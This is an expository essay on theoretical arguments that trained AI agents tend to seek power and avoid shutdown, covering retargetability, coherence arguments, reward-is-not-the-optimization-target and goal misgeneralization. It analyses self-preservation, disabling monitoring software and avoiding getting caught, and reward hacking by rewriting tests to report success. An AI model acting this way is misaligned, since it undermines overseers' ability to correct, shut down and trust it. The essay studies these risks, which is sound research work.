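The earlier sections count the goals under which each option is best, so their results predict behavior only for an agent that always finds its best option. Trained systems make mistakes, settle for good enough results and miss options they never explored. Turner and Tadepalli also proved their theorem about multiple swaps for many such agents. Their proof assumes retargetability instead of optimal choice. A system is retargetable if someone can redirect it toward other outcomes by changing a parameter, such as its reward function.

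Turner uses "retargetable" in much the same sense as the AI researcher Alex Flint, who contrasted a robot moving a vase to a certain spot with a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley. Changing a few entries in the robot's memory will make it move the vase somewhere else. The ball also ends up in a predictable place, but no small change to the ball will make it roll anywhere else.

### The definition and the theorem

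Let p(X | θ) be the probability that the procedure, with its parameter set to θ, brings about an outcome in the set X. Let A be a small set of outcomes, such as shutdown, and let B be a larger set, such as all outcomes that require the agent to stay on. Let Θ be the set of parameter settings we consider possible.

The procedure is n-fold retargetable from A to B if each orbit has n relabelings that meet the same condition as swaps of plausible goals. Each relabeling must turn every setting in Θ with p(A | θ) > p(B | θ) into a setting in Θ that makes B more likely than A, and no two relabelings may produce the same setting, even from different starting settings. As with those swaps, it follows that in every orbit, at least n times as many settings favor B as favor A.

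Suppose that ten settings in an orbit favor A and that n is 3. Each of the three relabelings turns these ten into ten distinct settings that favor B, because a relabeling never turns two settings into one. No two relabelings produce the same setting, so at least 30 settings favor B. The proof does not depend on how the procedure reaches its choice.

### Satisficers and other imperfect choosers

An agent might seem safer if it aimed for a good enough result, such as at least 100 paper clips, instead of as many as possible. Turner and Tadepalli define a satisficer as an agent that picks at random among the options whose expected utility reaches some threshold.

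Suppose a robot can switch itself off, or stay on and end up in the kitchen, the garage or the study. One of these four outcomes has a utility of 10, the others have 0, and the threshold is 5. If being off has the utility of 10, the robot switches off. If we swap that utility with the utility of any room, the robot stays on. So the robot stays on under three of the four ways to assign these utilities.

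If more outcomes pass the threshold, no relabeling makes shutdown more likely than staying on.

| Outcomes that pass | Relabelings | Relabelings in which shutdown passes | Chance of shutdown in those | Average chance of shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The average is always 1/4 because the satisficer's choice depends only on utilities, and the relabelings give every outcome each utility equally often. The average is also 1/4 for two other kinds of agent. A softmax chooser, which Turner and Tadepalli call Boltzmann-rational, picks each option with a probability proportional to e^(u/T), where u is the option's expected utility and T is a "temperature". Higher temperatures make the choice more random. At a temperature of 5, the robot switches off with probability 71% if being off is worth 10,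 and with probability 10% under each of the other three relabelings. An agent that draws three options at random, with repeats allowed, and takes the best would switch off with probability 58% if being off is worth 10, and 14% under each of the others.

Even an agent that tries to minimize utility has the same tendency. The theorem covers every procedure whose choice depends only on the options' expected utilities, provided that the relabelings exchange options the agent has. A mixture of such procedures also has this tendency.

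However, the agent must choose among outcomes and be able to bring about the one it chooses. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to driving to a randomly chosen destination rather than turning the steering wheel at random. A ghost will soon eat Pac-Man if he moves at random, but if he instead picks a final screen at random and plays until he reaches it, he will probably have to survive for a while first.

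A rule that always picks the same outcome is not retargetable. Imitation is a more useful exception, because a system that copies what people do has no utility function whose values someone could swap, and it is biased toward ordinary human behavior. The same issue arises with quantilizers, which choose at random from the best few percent of options as weighted by some starting distribution. Turner and Tadepalli prove their result for quantilizers that start with all options equally likely. They conjecture that it also holds if every option in the larger set is at least as likely as every option in the smaller one. A starting distribution based on human behavior might not meet that condition.

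A reader of Turner and Tadepalli connected the theorem with a result by the philosopher Elliott Thornley about agents that don't care which actions they take to influence a shutdown button. The reader suggested that an agent may have to care about means as well as ends if it is to let people correct it. This fits Turner's earlier finding that the tendency to survive disappears when utility can depend on actions.

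### Leaving the first room in *Montezuma's Revenge*

*Montezuma's Revenge* is an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of traps and collects keys, swords, torches and amulets. It is hard for AI systems to learn because rewards are rare. Turner and Tadepalli analyzed when an agent would leave the first room.

Turner and Tadepalli begin with the agent's first move, which can be up, down, left, right or a jump. Suppose a learning algorithm tries the moves, records the reward for each, and then settles on the best. If it settles on "down", swapping the rewards can redirect it to any of the other four moves, so the arrangements of the rewards that lead to another move outnumber those that lead to "down" by at least four to one. The learner can be imperfect, but it must try the move with the highest reward. By Turner and Tadepalli's bound, a learner that explores on a tenth of its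 trials has at least a 92% chance of finding that move within 100 trials.

If every move except "down" killed the agent, this tendency would lead to its death under most arrangements of the rewards. For the agent to tend toward survival, people have to be able to redirect it toward different later outcomes, not just different immediate actions.

Turner and Tadepalli therefore consider the screen that the agent sees after 1,000 steps. Screens that can appear only if the agent has left the first room far outnumber the rest, because leaving makes more rooms, scores and inventories possible. Suppose that any screen can have any reward and that the agent maximizes the reward for the final screen. Then n is the number of screens that require leaving divided by the number that don't, rounded down.

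Real designers would not assign a separate reward to every screen, so Turner and Tadepalli also consider a reward that adds a fixed amount for each item in the final inventory. An agent that stays in the first room can get only a key. Suppose it stays because the key is worth more than anything it could bring back from elsewhere. Swapping the key's value with that of the sword, the torch or the amulet then makes it leave, so at least three times as many arrangements of the item values favor leaving as favor staying.

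Whether a real training algorithm behaves this way depends on how well it explores. DQN, an algorithm from 2015, doesn't learn to leave the first room, so rewards outside that room can't affect what it learns, and swapping rewards can't make it leave. An algorithm that explores three more rooms can find the sword. If it stays in the first room for a valuable key, swapping the rewards for the key and the sword should make it leave. Turner and Tadepalli expect Go-Explore, a newer algorithm that explores much better, to be even more retargetable. They exclude the case where every item has zero reward, because swapping the rewards then has no effect and a learner without any reward tends to stay where it is.

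The analysis of these algorithms is informal and relies on how they explore rather than on experiments that swap the rewards and retrain. In the sword example, Turner and Tadepalli assume that the agent can end up with both the sword and the key, and that both have positive values. An agent that found the best inventory would therefore leave under every arrangement of the values, so the swap matters only for learners that don't find it.

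Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better algorithms will usually be more retargetable, because a good training method should work for many tasks. In 2022 they thought the only reason training an agent was not yet dangerous was that agents could not learn the complex behavior needed to stay on against their designers' wishes. But poor exploration can break the symmetry permanently. In Turner's example, only two out of a trillion actions lead to a certain outcome, so a learner with a realistic number of trials will almost never find that outcome, however large the reward.

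### Why this avoids the vacuity objection

Shah's construction starts with one policy and fits a utility function to it, whereas retargetability is a property of the process that produces policies. Suppose two factories have each made a twitching robot. The first makes twitching robots whatever reward its operators enter. The second trains each robot on the reward entered, and this time its operators rewarded twitching. The two robots behave identically, and the same utility function fits both. An observer can tell the factories apart by entering a different reward in each. Only the second factory might then produce a robot that guards its plug.

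The parameter doesn't have to be a utility function either, and the agent doesn't need preferences. In one of Turner and Tadepalli's examples, Pac-Man runs into the ghost if the parameter is 1 and avoids it if the parameter is any whole number from 2 to 6. The 1 can be swapped with any of the other five numbers, so five times as many settings lead to survival as to death.

The example also shows that the theorem's prediction depends on the facts about the parameter. If 1 led to survival and the other five numbers led to the ghost, the same theorem would predict a tendency toward death. To apply it to a real system, we need to know what people can change and how the system responds. Developers could find out by training agents in simulated environments with many different rewards. Such experiments could not test the bare claim that an agent maximizes some utility function.

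Because the argument is now about processes rather than agents, it implies little about any single agent. A reader of Jannes Elstner's introduction to these theorems argued that they show only what tends to happen when someone selects from a group of possible agents. Elstner replied that the parameter belongs to the training procedure. He agreed with the reader about Turner's work, but thought that later work by the AI researcher Victoria Krakovna improved on it by no longer picking reward functions at random.

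### What a majority of settings means

A setting counts in favor of staying on if staying on is even slightly more likely than shutdown. Suppose four settings are equally likely, and an agent stays on with 51% probability under three of them and 0% under the fourth. Three-quarters of the settings favor staying on, but the agent stays on only about 38% of the time. The satisficer and the softmax chooser avoid this problem because they treat all outcomes alike, but a learning algorithm that finds some outcomes more easily than others might not.

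Another reader of Turner and Tadepalli found that their "most" relation can also be cyclic. The table below shows the reader's numbers, rescaled to probabilities.

| | Setting 1 | Setting 2 | Setting 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome X | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Outcome Y | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Outcome Z | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |

Two of the three settings make X more likely than Y, two make Y more likely than Z, and two make Z more likely than X, so we can't always rank outcomes by these majorities. The reader proposed adding up each outcome's probability across the orbit, which makes the three outcomes equal here. Turner called this "a nice contribution". The reader later found that such cycles can't arise if every probability is 0 or 1, so the problem affects some of the imperfect agents that the new theorem added, but not agents that always choose a single best option.

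### Developers choose their settings

Even a large majority of settings may include few that developers would choose. Thorstad points out that predicting behavior from the majority assumes designers have little ability to keep rewards away from catastrophic outcomes, and a critic would dispute that assumption.

Turner's answer is that developers can avoid bad settings only if they know which ones are bad, and that much of the alignment problem comes from not knowing what a given objective will lead to. We can put this in numbers. Suppose one of n + 1 settings is safe, and developers recognize it with probability r and otherwise pick at random. They choose the safe setting with probability

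r + (1 − r)/(n + 1).

If r is 0 and there are 99 unsafe settings, the probability is 1%. If r is 0.9, it is about 90%, and would be nearly the same with a million unsafe settings. We can use the theorem to learn about n, but once n is large, the probability depends almost entirely on r.

In a well-known example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, people ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it gives everyone tumors to test treatments. The example suggests that r could be low. Thorstad replies that this is a problem for systems that need a simple formula for a goal, and that language models understand instructions better than those systems do. When Thorstad gave GPT-4o the goal of curing cancer as quickly as possible and asked whether it would infect all humans with tumors, it refused and gave moral reasons.

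In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) had already answered a similar point by arguing that an AI might know what people want without acting on it. GPT-4o's reply is some evidence that developers can steer a model's answers toward what people want. It is weaker evidence about what a more capable agent would do with real laboratories, and the question had pointed out the danger.

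Turner and Tadepalli also need a link between the reward and what a trained agent pursues. They speculate that a very capable agent may pursue goals it represents internally, and that different rewards would produce different goals, much as changing a person's reward circuitry would change their priorities. If so, training would tend to produce power-seeking agents for most settings of the reward function. Thorstad objects that this goes well beyond what they proved and needs a separate argument. Thorstad also finds it odd to use a framework that captures only part of human thinking to model an agent clever enough to disempower humanity.

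Turner has since become less confident in this line of work. In his 2022 dissertation, he predicted that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world, and he put the chance that unaligned AI would wipe out humanity within fifty years at about 70% unless the field changed course. When he shared the retargetability paper on a forum in 2023, he still thought that, unlike the paper on optimal policies, it might apply to realistic agents, but he worried that sharing it would reinforce misguided ideas about utility maximization. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), he wrote that he had "personally misdirected thousands of hours on proving power-seeking theorems" because of the idea that reinforcement learning produces agents that maximize reward. Later that year he added that he was no longer so pessimistic about technical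 alignment.

This change of mind affects the two papers differently. The theorem about optimal policies applies to a trained agent only if the agent maximizes its reward function. The retargetability theorem requires only that changing the reward redirects the agent's behavior in the right way, which could be true even if reward is just a signal that shapes the agent during training. Turner and Tadepalli had noted in their paper that a trained agent may not pursue its reward function outside the situations it was trained on. How changing the reward affects the agent's behavior there depends on training and can't be determined by counting swaps.

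## Reasons to expect agents that care about outcomes

Some defenders of the risk argument base it on how people train and use AI, not on counting goals. They argue that this training and use will produce outcome-directed agents, whose choices depend mainly on later results and not on the actions themselves. If they are right, it matters little that some utility function also fits a twitching robot, because nobody will build one.

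### The argument in two parts

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes set out this reply in a discussion of Shah's argument, years after Shah published it in 2018. Byrnes divides the case for danger into two claims:

1. Outcomes are what matters to the agent, for some reason that the argument has to supply.
2. If outcomes are what matters to an agent, then it will pursue dangerous instrumental goals once it is competent enough.

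On this reading, Shah's twitching robot shows only that the second claim isn't enough by itself.

The second claim resembles the results in earlier sections and has similar exceptions, such as the agents in the small example that preferred the blank screen. How far ahead the agent looks also matters. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 2*, calls preferences "consequentialist" if they concern the state of the world after a course of action is over, especially long after. He thinks such preferences make an agent both powerful and dangerous. The best way to accomplish something ambitious is to want it to end up accomplished, and an agent that wants this has reason to gather resources and keep operating.

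Part of the dispute is about the word "coherent". If it means that an agent does well by its own preferences, then coherence can't show that those preferences are about outcomes. Coherence does imply this if the word means that the agent is effective at bringing about future outcomes, but Byrnes considers that partly circular. Another participant objected that people use "coherence arguments" for a broad family of arguments, many of which do imply goal-directed behavior. Whichever usage we adopt, we still have to explain why an AI would care about outcomes.

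### Training that grades results

Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose writings did much to spread the coherence arguments, thinks Shah's objection misses how they work in practice. Almost any training that scores agents on later outcomes will penalize an agent that gives up resources on a series of trades that leaves it where it started. Yudkowsky thinks natural selection penalized such behavior in animals too, which is why they mostly behave as if they had ranked desires. Training would select against an agent that trades in circles even though one can always invent a preference that its whole history of trades satisfies.

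Suppose developers score an agent by the cash it holds at the end of the day. If each trip around the circle costs three cents, an agent that makes a hundred trips finishes $3 behind one that stays put, even if it enjoyed every trade. If the developers instead scored agents by the number of trades, the circular trader would score higher. Yudkowsky's argument therefore depends on developers grading later outcomes. Byrnes accepts the argument as valid support for the first claim, and says that developers already train AI systems this way, especially through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this method, a program checks the result of a task, such as whether code passes its tests, and the reward depends on that check.

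A checker that scores a system's results usually ignores how the system got them. *Foom & Doom 2* mentions a reward for passing tests that an agent can also collect by replacing the tests with code that always reports success. An agent that disliked cheating would earn less reward than one that cared only about the result. However, a task that ends in an hour gives no direct reward for caring about next year. Longer tasks reward longer plans, so they are better evidence for the kind of concern for outcomes that the risk argument depends on.

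How much this training shapes a system also depends on where the system's abilities come from. Byrnes argues that language models get most of theirs by imitating human text, and that training on human feedback then gently favors the more helpful of the behaviors they already have. He expects brain-like AI to replace language models, and reinforcement learning would build that AI's behavior from scratch. A reader of his *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* pointed out that reinforcement learning makes up a growing share of language models' training, which should make us less confident in the contrast he draws.

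### Coherence as a force

Grace thinks Shah's argument relies too much on logical implication. Coherence could make some behaviors more likely without ruling any out. An agent's own preferences can also be inconsistent even if an observer can find a utility function that fits its behavior. Grace compares two couples in parked cars. One couple is enjoying their conversation, while the other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. The second couple will probably drive off once they settle the argument.

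Grace gives the example of an AI assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and later accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week and can't attend the classes that justified the upgrade. The assistant might have wanted this exact sequence of purchases, but if it wants the user to have both money and a good membership, and has weighed them inconsistently, it has a reason to change how it decides.

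Grace describes three routes by which coherence could influence AI systems:

- An agent might revise its own conflicting preferences.
- Designers, or a selection process that rewards success, might make agents more coherent.
- Coherent agents might outcompete incoherent ones.

Grace mainly works out the first. An agent that revises its preferences will probably end up with a less wasteful version of what it already wanted. If it has valued a red ball at anywhere from ten to fifteen blue ones, it is more likely to settle on twelve than to develop an unrelated desire, such as riding a dolphin. Few agents that start with ordinary preferences would end up wanting only to twitch.

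The argument needs an agent that already has something like preferences. Shah replied that it explains how a system that weakly has goals could come to have them strongly, but that the step from being intelligent to having goals at all is weaker. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) also finds some pressure toward coherence, and arguably toward goal-directedness, in agents that are already minimally goal-directed. Nobody knows how strong this pressure is, and Grace notes that humans are still incoherent after hundreds of thousands of years.

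The pressure to self-reform also acts only on conflicts among an agent's preferences. Grace agrees that an agent that always values red balls more on Tuesdays has no internal reason to stop, because it isn't contradicting itself. The same should be true of an agent that consistently cares about telling the truth, whatever the results. Self-reform could help an agent that half-heartedly pursues outcomes do so more effectively, but it gives an agent no reason to care about outcomes instead of actions.

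### Whether incoherent agents must lose out

The second and third routes assume that incoherence leaves an agent worse off. In *There are no coherence theorems* (February 2023), Thornley disputes a common argument for this, claiming that none of the theorems people cite shows that an agent must maximize expected utility to avoid dominated strategies. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem describes which preferences an expected-utility maximizer can have, and does not concern dominated strategies. The complete class theorem does concern them, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

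Thornley concentrates on completeness. Suppose someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album prefers neither. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer the egg. If they still prefer neither, they have what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and their preferences are incomplete.

Defenders of completeness reply that such a person can lose money. The person might swap the egg and a dollar for the album, and then swap the album for the egg alone. They don't prefer what they give up at either step, yet they end up a dollar poorer. Thornley answers that they can avoid the second swap by following a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option they have already turned down. The egg alone is worse than the egg and a dollar, so they keep the album. If their strict preferences are transitive and they can foresee the trades and their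 own later choices, this policy protects them from every trap of this kind and never requires them to act against a preference.

One critic replied that the cited theorems are real theorems about agents that are coherent in a certain sense, and that completeness is a reasonable requirement. The first point is mostly about what to call the theorems. The second needs an argument, because Thornley's policy avoids the loss that was supposed to make incomplete preferences unreasonable.

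This conclusion and Shah's can both be true. Thornley holds that no utility function represents the preferences of an agent with preferential gaps among things like eggs and albums, while Shah fits a utility function to the agent's behavior over whole histories.

Thornley's argument weakens the third of Grace's routes, since a rival can't exploit an agent merely because its preferences are incomplete. It gives less reason to think that such an agent is safe. A collector who can't rank the egg and the album still wants to keep both from a thief. An AI with incomplete preferences could likewise have strong reasons to resist shutdown if it preferred several outcomes to being shut down, even if it couldn't rank those outcomes against each other.

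### Competition and the demand for agents

Byrnes illustrates the missing premise with a classroom stock market. The students don't care how much pretend money they finish with, but they love making the prices match their favorite funny numbers. Anyone who wanted the money could make easy profits. The students don't take those profits, although they are doing well by their own standards.

One reply was that the pranksters would soon run out of money, so traders who happened to behave coherently would dominate the market. This seems right if the market runs long enough and some traders keep their money. But the reply depends on money determining who can keep trading, whereas developers and customers decide which AI systems to copy and run, and they can stop using a profitable system if they dislike its methods.

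People will often want AI systems that get results. Shah agrees that people will want systems that find actions with good long-term consequences, but thinks it is only plausible, not necessary, that they will also want the systems to carry out those actions on their own. A company that hires a coding agent pays for working software. It probably also wants its backups intact and its employees in charge, and would be angry if the agent finished early by disregarding either. Commercial demand is therefore good evidence that AI systems will care about outcomes to some extent, but much weaker evidence that they will care about nothing else.

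Competition between AI systems could further favor agents that care about outcomes. In a comment on *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options*, Byrnes notes that an AI that cares only about future paperclips will make more of them, other things equal, than one that also cares about keeping humans in control. The essay's author replies that having the most effect on the future isn't quite the same as outcompeting everyone else. An AI that wanted only to map one branch of mathematics might do best by creating researchers who loved mathematics in general, because they would need less supervision. The world would then be filled with agents whose goals differed from those of the AI that made them.

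Byrnes also doubts that competition will make AI purely outcome-directed, because he thinks one AI could end the competition before losing its other preferences. Like all humans, John von Neumann cared about more than distant outcomes. Byrnes is confident that an AI comparable to a million very fast, telepathic copies of von Neumann could still prevent any rival from ever coming into existence.

### Agents that also care how they act

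Most people care both about outcomes and about how they behave. They want to be rich, for example, but won't commit murder for money. An AI could have the same mixture of preferences, and *Foom & Doom 2* treats this as a possible route to safety. Byrnes strongly expects a superintelligent AI to have some consequentialist preferences, but thinks it could have other kinds too.

Some people expect preferences about outcomes to override an AI's other preferences as it becomes smarter and more reflective. They think even an AI that cared a great deal about being honest and only a little about the distant future would eventually drop its honesty. Byrnes has seen no good argument for this. An agent that values honesty now will see a plan to stop valuing it as bad. He also rejects the idea that an AI would treat such preferences as rules to obey grudgingly while it hunts for loopholes, since someone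 who sincerely wants to be a good friend applies their full intelligence to being one.

By that reasoning, the agent would keep the preference, but it can still trade it off against others. Suppose an AI values finishing a project at 10, and disabling its monitoring software would raise its chance of success from 80% to 95%. Disabling the software is then worth 1.5, so an AI that dislikes the act itself by 5 will leave the software alone. If the project is worth 100, disabling the software is worth 15, and the AI will do it despite the same dislike. Preferences about actions can also fail to rule out indirect ways of causing the same result. Byrnes points out that an AI that wanted only to be virtuous might still build a ruthless paperclip maximizer, by accident or because of how it defined virtue.

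Byrnes is more worried about learning that continues for a long time without human input. In the discussion of *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, he imagines sealing millions of language models in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years, then opening it to find whole new fields of science. The models would need some way to decide which new ideas to keep. He argues that only a standard based on consequences would prevent errors from piling up, and that what the models had learned from human text would gradually lose its influence. He doubts language models could make this kind of progress, but thinks any system that could would become ruthless in the process.

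One commenter thought it more than 50% likely that training a model to have a good character, and repeating that training as it learned, would keep it from becoming ruthless. Byrnes answered that if a fixed AI judge graded the model's character, strong training would teach the model to fool the judge, while weak training would eventually fail to restore its good character. Another reply was that people also learn from whether their plans succeed, but often notice when success has led them away from their values. Byrnes's case looks stronger in the sealed world than it would in ordinary use, where developers can keep checking a system's behavior as long as they control it. In *Sympathy for both sides of the egregious misalignment debate*, Byrnes (2026) still sees good reasons to expect ruthless superintelligence unless someone invents better alignment techniques.

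*How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that people don't need to build AI whose long-term goals they would be happy to see it pursue to the extreme. The argument applies especially to AI of intermediate capability, which could help with safety research.

### Whether aversion to power is as likely as attraction

Preferences about actions could in principle make an AI avoid power. Tarsney suggests that if we know nothing about an agent's goals, we have no more reason to expect it to dislike power than to like it. These possibilities would then cancel out, and any usefulness of power for other goals would make the agent more likely to seek power than to avoid it.

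In the monitoring example, suppose an agent's attitude to the act of disabling the software is equally likely to be any number from −10 to 10. The agent disables the software if this number plus the gain from a better chance of success is above zero. Now suppose training to defer to people lowers every agent's attitude by 5, so the range becomes −15 to 5.

| Value of finishing the project | Gain from disabling the software | Chance of disabling it, balanced attitudes | Chance after training |
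|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 57.5% | 32.5% |
| 40 | 6 | 80% | 55% |
| 100 | 15 | 100% | 100% |

An agent with balanced attitudes is always more likely than not to disable the software, but only slightly if its feelings about actions are strong compared with what it stands to gain. Training upsets this balance by making the agent averse to disabling the software, which reverses the prediction in the first row. It doesn't change the prediction in the last row, because the aversion is limited and the stakes are high. An agent with an absolute aversion would leave the software alone in all three rows.

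Developers train AI systems to refuse some requests and to defer to people, so we know something about the systems' attitudes. But developers also train them on tasks that reward results. If an agent earns 1 for finishing the project and 0 otherwise, it averages 0.95 when it disables the software and 0.80 when it doesn't. With a penalty of 1 for getting caught, disabling the software earns less reward on average only if the developers catch the agent more than 15% of the time. Even then, the agent could learn to avoid getting caught rather than to leave the software alone, as Byrnes points out about rewards of this kind.

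## From training rewards to the goals a model learns

An agent rewarded for finishing projects might learn to pursue finished projects, reward, or something else that led to the same behavior in training. To apply the theorems to a trained system, we need to know which of these goals training tends to produce.

### What a reward does to a network

Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that we should not expect trained agents to pursue reward. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses reward over the task when it can have only one. For example, a reward optimizer trained with rewards for eating pizza would skip the pizza if it could get the reward another way, and would ignore pizza that earned no reward.

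The argument depends on what the training algorithm does with the reward. In REINFORCE, one of the simplest algorithms of this kind, a network gives each action a probability and the agent picks one at random. The algorithm then changes the network's parameters θ by

α × r × ∇ log π(a | s),

where r is the reward, α is a step size, π(a | s) is the probability that the network gave to action a in situation s, and the gradient ∇ points toward parameters that make the action more likely.

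Suppose a robot has a single parameter, θ, and goes left with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). If it goes left and earns a reward of 1, training with a step size of 1 raises θ from 0 to 0.5 and the probability from 50% to 62%. A reward of 2 would have raised the probability to 73%. The reward sets the size of the change, but the robot doesn't need to take the reward as an input or represent it. A reward that the robot never collects doesn't change θ, however large it is.

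Turner describes this as reward chiseling patterns of thought into the network. If the smell of cheese draws an agent to the pizza, the reward strengthens its attraction to cheese. If the agent eats the pizza because it expects a reward, the update strengthens that motive instead. The update rule therefore allows for agents that want reward. Turner predicts that agents will not come to value reward primarily for its own sake, but this prediction is about which patterns arise in the first place and does not follow from the update rule.

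In 2023 he added that the essay addresses model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust behavior directly without building a model of the world to plan with. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports the writer Gwern's counterclaim that a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms do optimize reward. This is clearly true of a program that predicts the reward of each possible plan and carries out the best one.

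Some of the disagreement comes from using the word "goal" in two senses. *Two notions of a goal* distinguishes target states, which an agent acts to bring about, from success metrics, which determine how learning changes the agent. An agent whose training has ended still acts, but a success metric no longer changes it. People keep learning while they act.

Some language models write the expected answers to a test into their code. Turner argues that this doesn't refute him, because the models have found an unintended way to do the task, which is different from searching for whatever would maximize the score. The cheating is consistent with either a goal of passing the tests or a goal of getting reward, so it can't show which goal training produced.

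### Ngo's criticism and what Turner kept

In May 2023 Turner added a warning to an early essay about the power-seeking theorems, saying that it was correct but "practically irrelevant to alignment". He had already given the same warning about the pixel-flipping argument. He added that real policies are not optimal and that the usual role of reward is to update the network.

Ngo had made similar criticisms years before. He agreed that a highly intelligent planner without goals would probably develop convergent instrumental goals if it were trained on a random reward function. But developers start with a randomly initialized network, and Ngo expected that such a network, trained on a random reward, would soon get stuck and never form the concept of a goal. Developers also choose the rewards throughout training, so they might end up with an intelligent system that still lacked the traits needed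 for large-scale ambition.

Ngo also thought that optimal policies were the wrong thing to study. A human brain that was optimal for reproduction would contain enormous amounts of knowledge at birth, but this doesn't help us predict what people do. Turner answered that a simplified model is a reasonable place to start. If we can see that avoiding shutdown would serve most goals better, then a reasonably intelligent agent should see it too, even if it isn't optimal.

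That reply doesn't address another of Ngo's points, that the goals agents learn may be very unlike the reward functions in the theorems. Gradient descent, which adjusts a network step by step to improve its score, may easily produce agents that follow rules and hardly ever produce planners. Agents could then do well on almost any reward function without wanting power.

Turner later wrote that Ngo had been right and that his own failure to listen had been a serious error. He still held, more narrowly, that the theorems may be informative about a utility function inside an agent, if the agent has a planner that uses this function to score the outcomes it predicts. The outcomes to count would then be the ones the planner distinguishes, regardless of which states the developers had in mind.

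Belrose and Pope doubt that even an internal objective would have the feared effect. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, they imagine a hospital system that has a language model generate surgical plans and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. Generating more plans would turn up ones that fool the classifier, such as cleaning the operating room forever and never operating, but would not lead the system to blackmail the hospital's administrators. This is a good reason not to infer that a system is ambitious just because it has an objective. But their planner judges plans by how much they resemble past cases, so the example doesn't cover a planner that accurately predicts each plan's consequences, which would match Turner's claim better.

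### Goals that fit the training data

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) extended the theorems from reward functions to learned goals. They assume that an agent learns a goal in training, which is an internal representation of which outcomes to favor. They also assume that this goal works like a reward function, though it may differ from the one the developers used. A goal is training-compatible if, in every state the agent visited in training, the action it learned to take is the best one according to that goal.

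In the video game CoinRun, researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a coin. The coin was always at the end of the level during training, so the goals "reach the coin" and "reach the end" were both consistent with the training rewards. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. This is an example of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent competently pursues an unintended goal in a new situation even though all the feedback in training was correct.

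Krakovna and Kramar then assume that training is equally likely to produce any of the training-compatible goals. The agent arrives in a state it has never visited, where one action shuts it down. None of the states it can reach from there appeared in training, and no state has a negative reward. The agent collects the reward for being shut down only once, unlike the robot in the hallway, which kept collecting its reward for being off.

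The proof uses recurrent states, which the agent can keep returning to. Let V be the discounted number of visits the agent can make to such a state, where a visit on the next step counts as 1, a visit on the step after that counts as γ, and so on. V grows without limit as γ approaches 1.

1. Suppose that shutdown is optimal under some goal. Its reward must then be at least V times the reward of the recurrent state, or the agent would do better to keep revisiting that state.
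2. Swap the two rewards. If V is greater than 1, the agent now does better by revisiting the recurrent state, so shutdown is no longer optimal.
3. The swap changes no reward in any state from training, so the new goal is training-compatible too.

With n recurrent states of this kind, there are n swaps, each leading to a different goal. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem then implies that each orbit has at least n goals that favor avoiding shutdown for every one that favors shutdown. If all the goals are equally likely, the agent avoids shutdown with a probability of at least n/(n + 1).

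### A small case

Suppose developers train a robot in a sealed house and then deliver it to an office building. From the lobby, it can switch itself off or enter one of three offices and stay there forever. If the discount factor γ is 0.9, staying in an office counts as 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10 visits, so the robot switches off only if being off is worth at least ten times as much as one visit to the best office.

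If the four rewards are 12, 1, 0.5 and 0, the robot switches off in the 6 of 24 arrangements that assign 12 to being off. It stays on in the other 18, or three quarters, which is exactly n/(n + 1) for n = 3. If the highest reward is 8, it stays on in all 24, because an office worth 1 earns 10 in total, more than the 8 for being off.

We can also draw each reward independently, with all values in a range equally likely.

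| Range of the rewards | Reward for being off | Chance that the robot switches off |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | Collected once | 0.025% |
| 0 to 1 | Collected at every step | 25% |
| −1 to 0 | Collected once | 86% |

The robot is a thousand times less likely to switch off in the first row than in the second, only because being off stops earning reward after one step. In the third row, every step in an office earns a negative reward, and switching off ends the losses. The result therefore depends heavily on the assumption that rewards are never negative. That assumption might suit an agent that earns points for as long as it runs, but not one that loses a point for every step until it finishes.

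None of these figures depends on what the robot learned in the house. A robot that had obeyed a thousand requests to switch off would have the same probabilities as one that had never heard such a request, because the model gives every unfamiliar state its own reward.

The third step of the proof also requires that the robot could not leave the house during training. If it could have walked to the offices, a robot with a goal that gave an office a very high reward would have gone there. Such a goal would not fit the robot's behavior in the house, so a swap could turn a training-compatible goal into an incompatible one.

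### Objections to the random draw

Krakovna and Kramar list their assumptions and ask for research on how likely they are to hold. *The Veto Variable* describes the result as replacing an idealization about optimality with one about training-compatibility. Turner objected more strongly, saying that experiments had already shown the assumption to be a poor approximation for some typical agents. CoinRun illustrates the problem. A randomly drawn goal would give unrelated rewards to the unfamiliar states of a new level, and the agent would head for the state with the highest reward. That state would be very unlikely to be the end of the level every time.

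Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, disputes the same assumption with an example similar to that of the old lady crossing the street. Someone who comes across an unattended albino snake for the first time could steal it, kill it or use it to scare children, but people who have learned not to steal will walk away. Thorstad argues that current AI systems also learn general features, such as what theft is, and apply them to new cases, so a model that would not steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one.

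The same applies to the robot. If its goal depends on features that the house and the office share, like the rewards in Turner's gridworlds, then what it learned about shutdown requests in the house will also affect what it does in the lobby. Thorstad accepts that current training may include too little experience of shutdown requests and catastrophic risks, but points out that the theorem doesn't show that it does.

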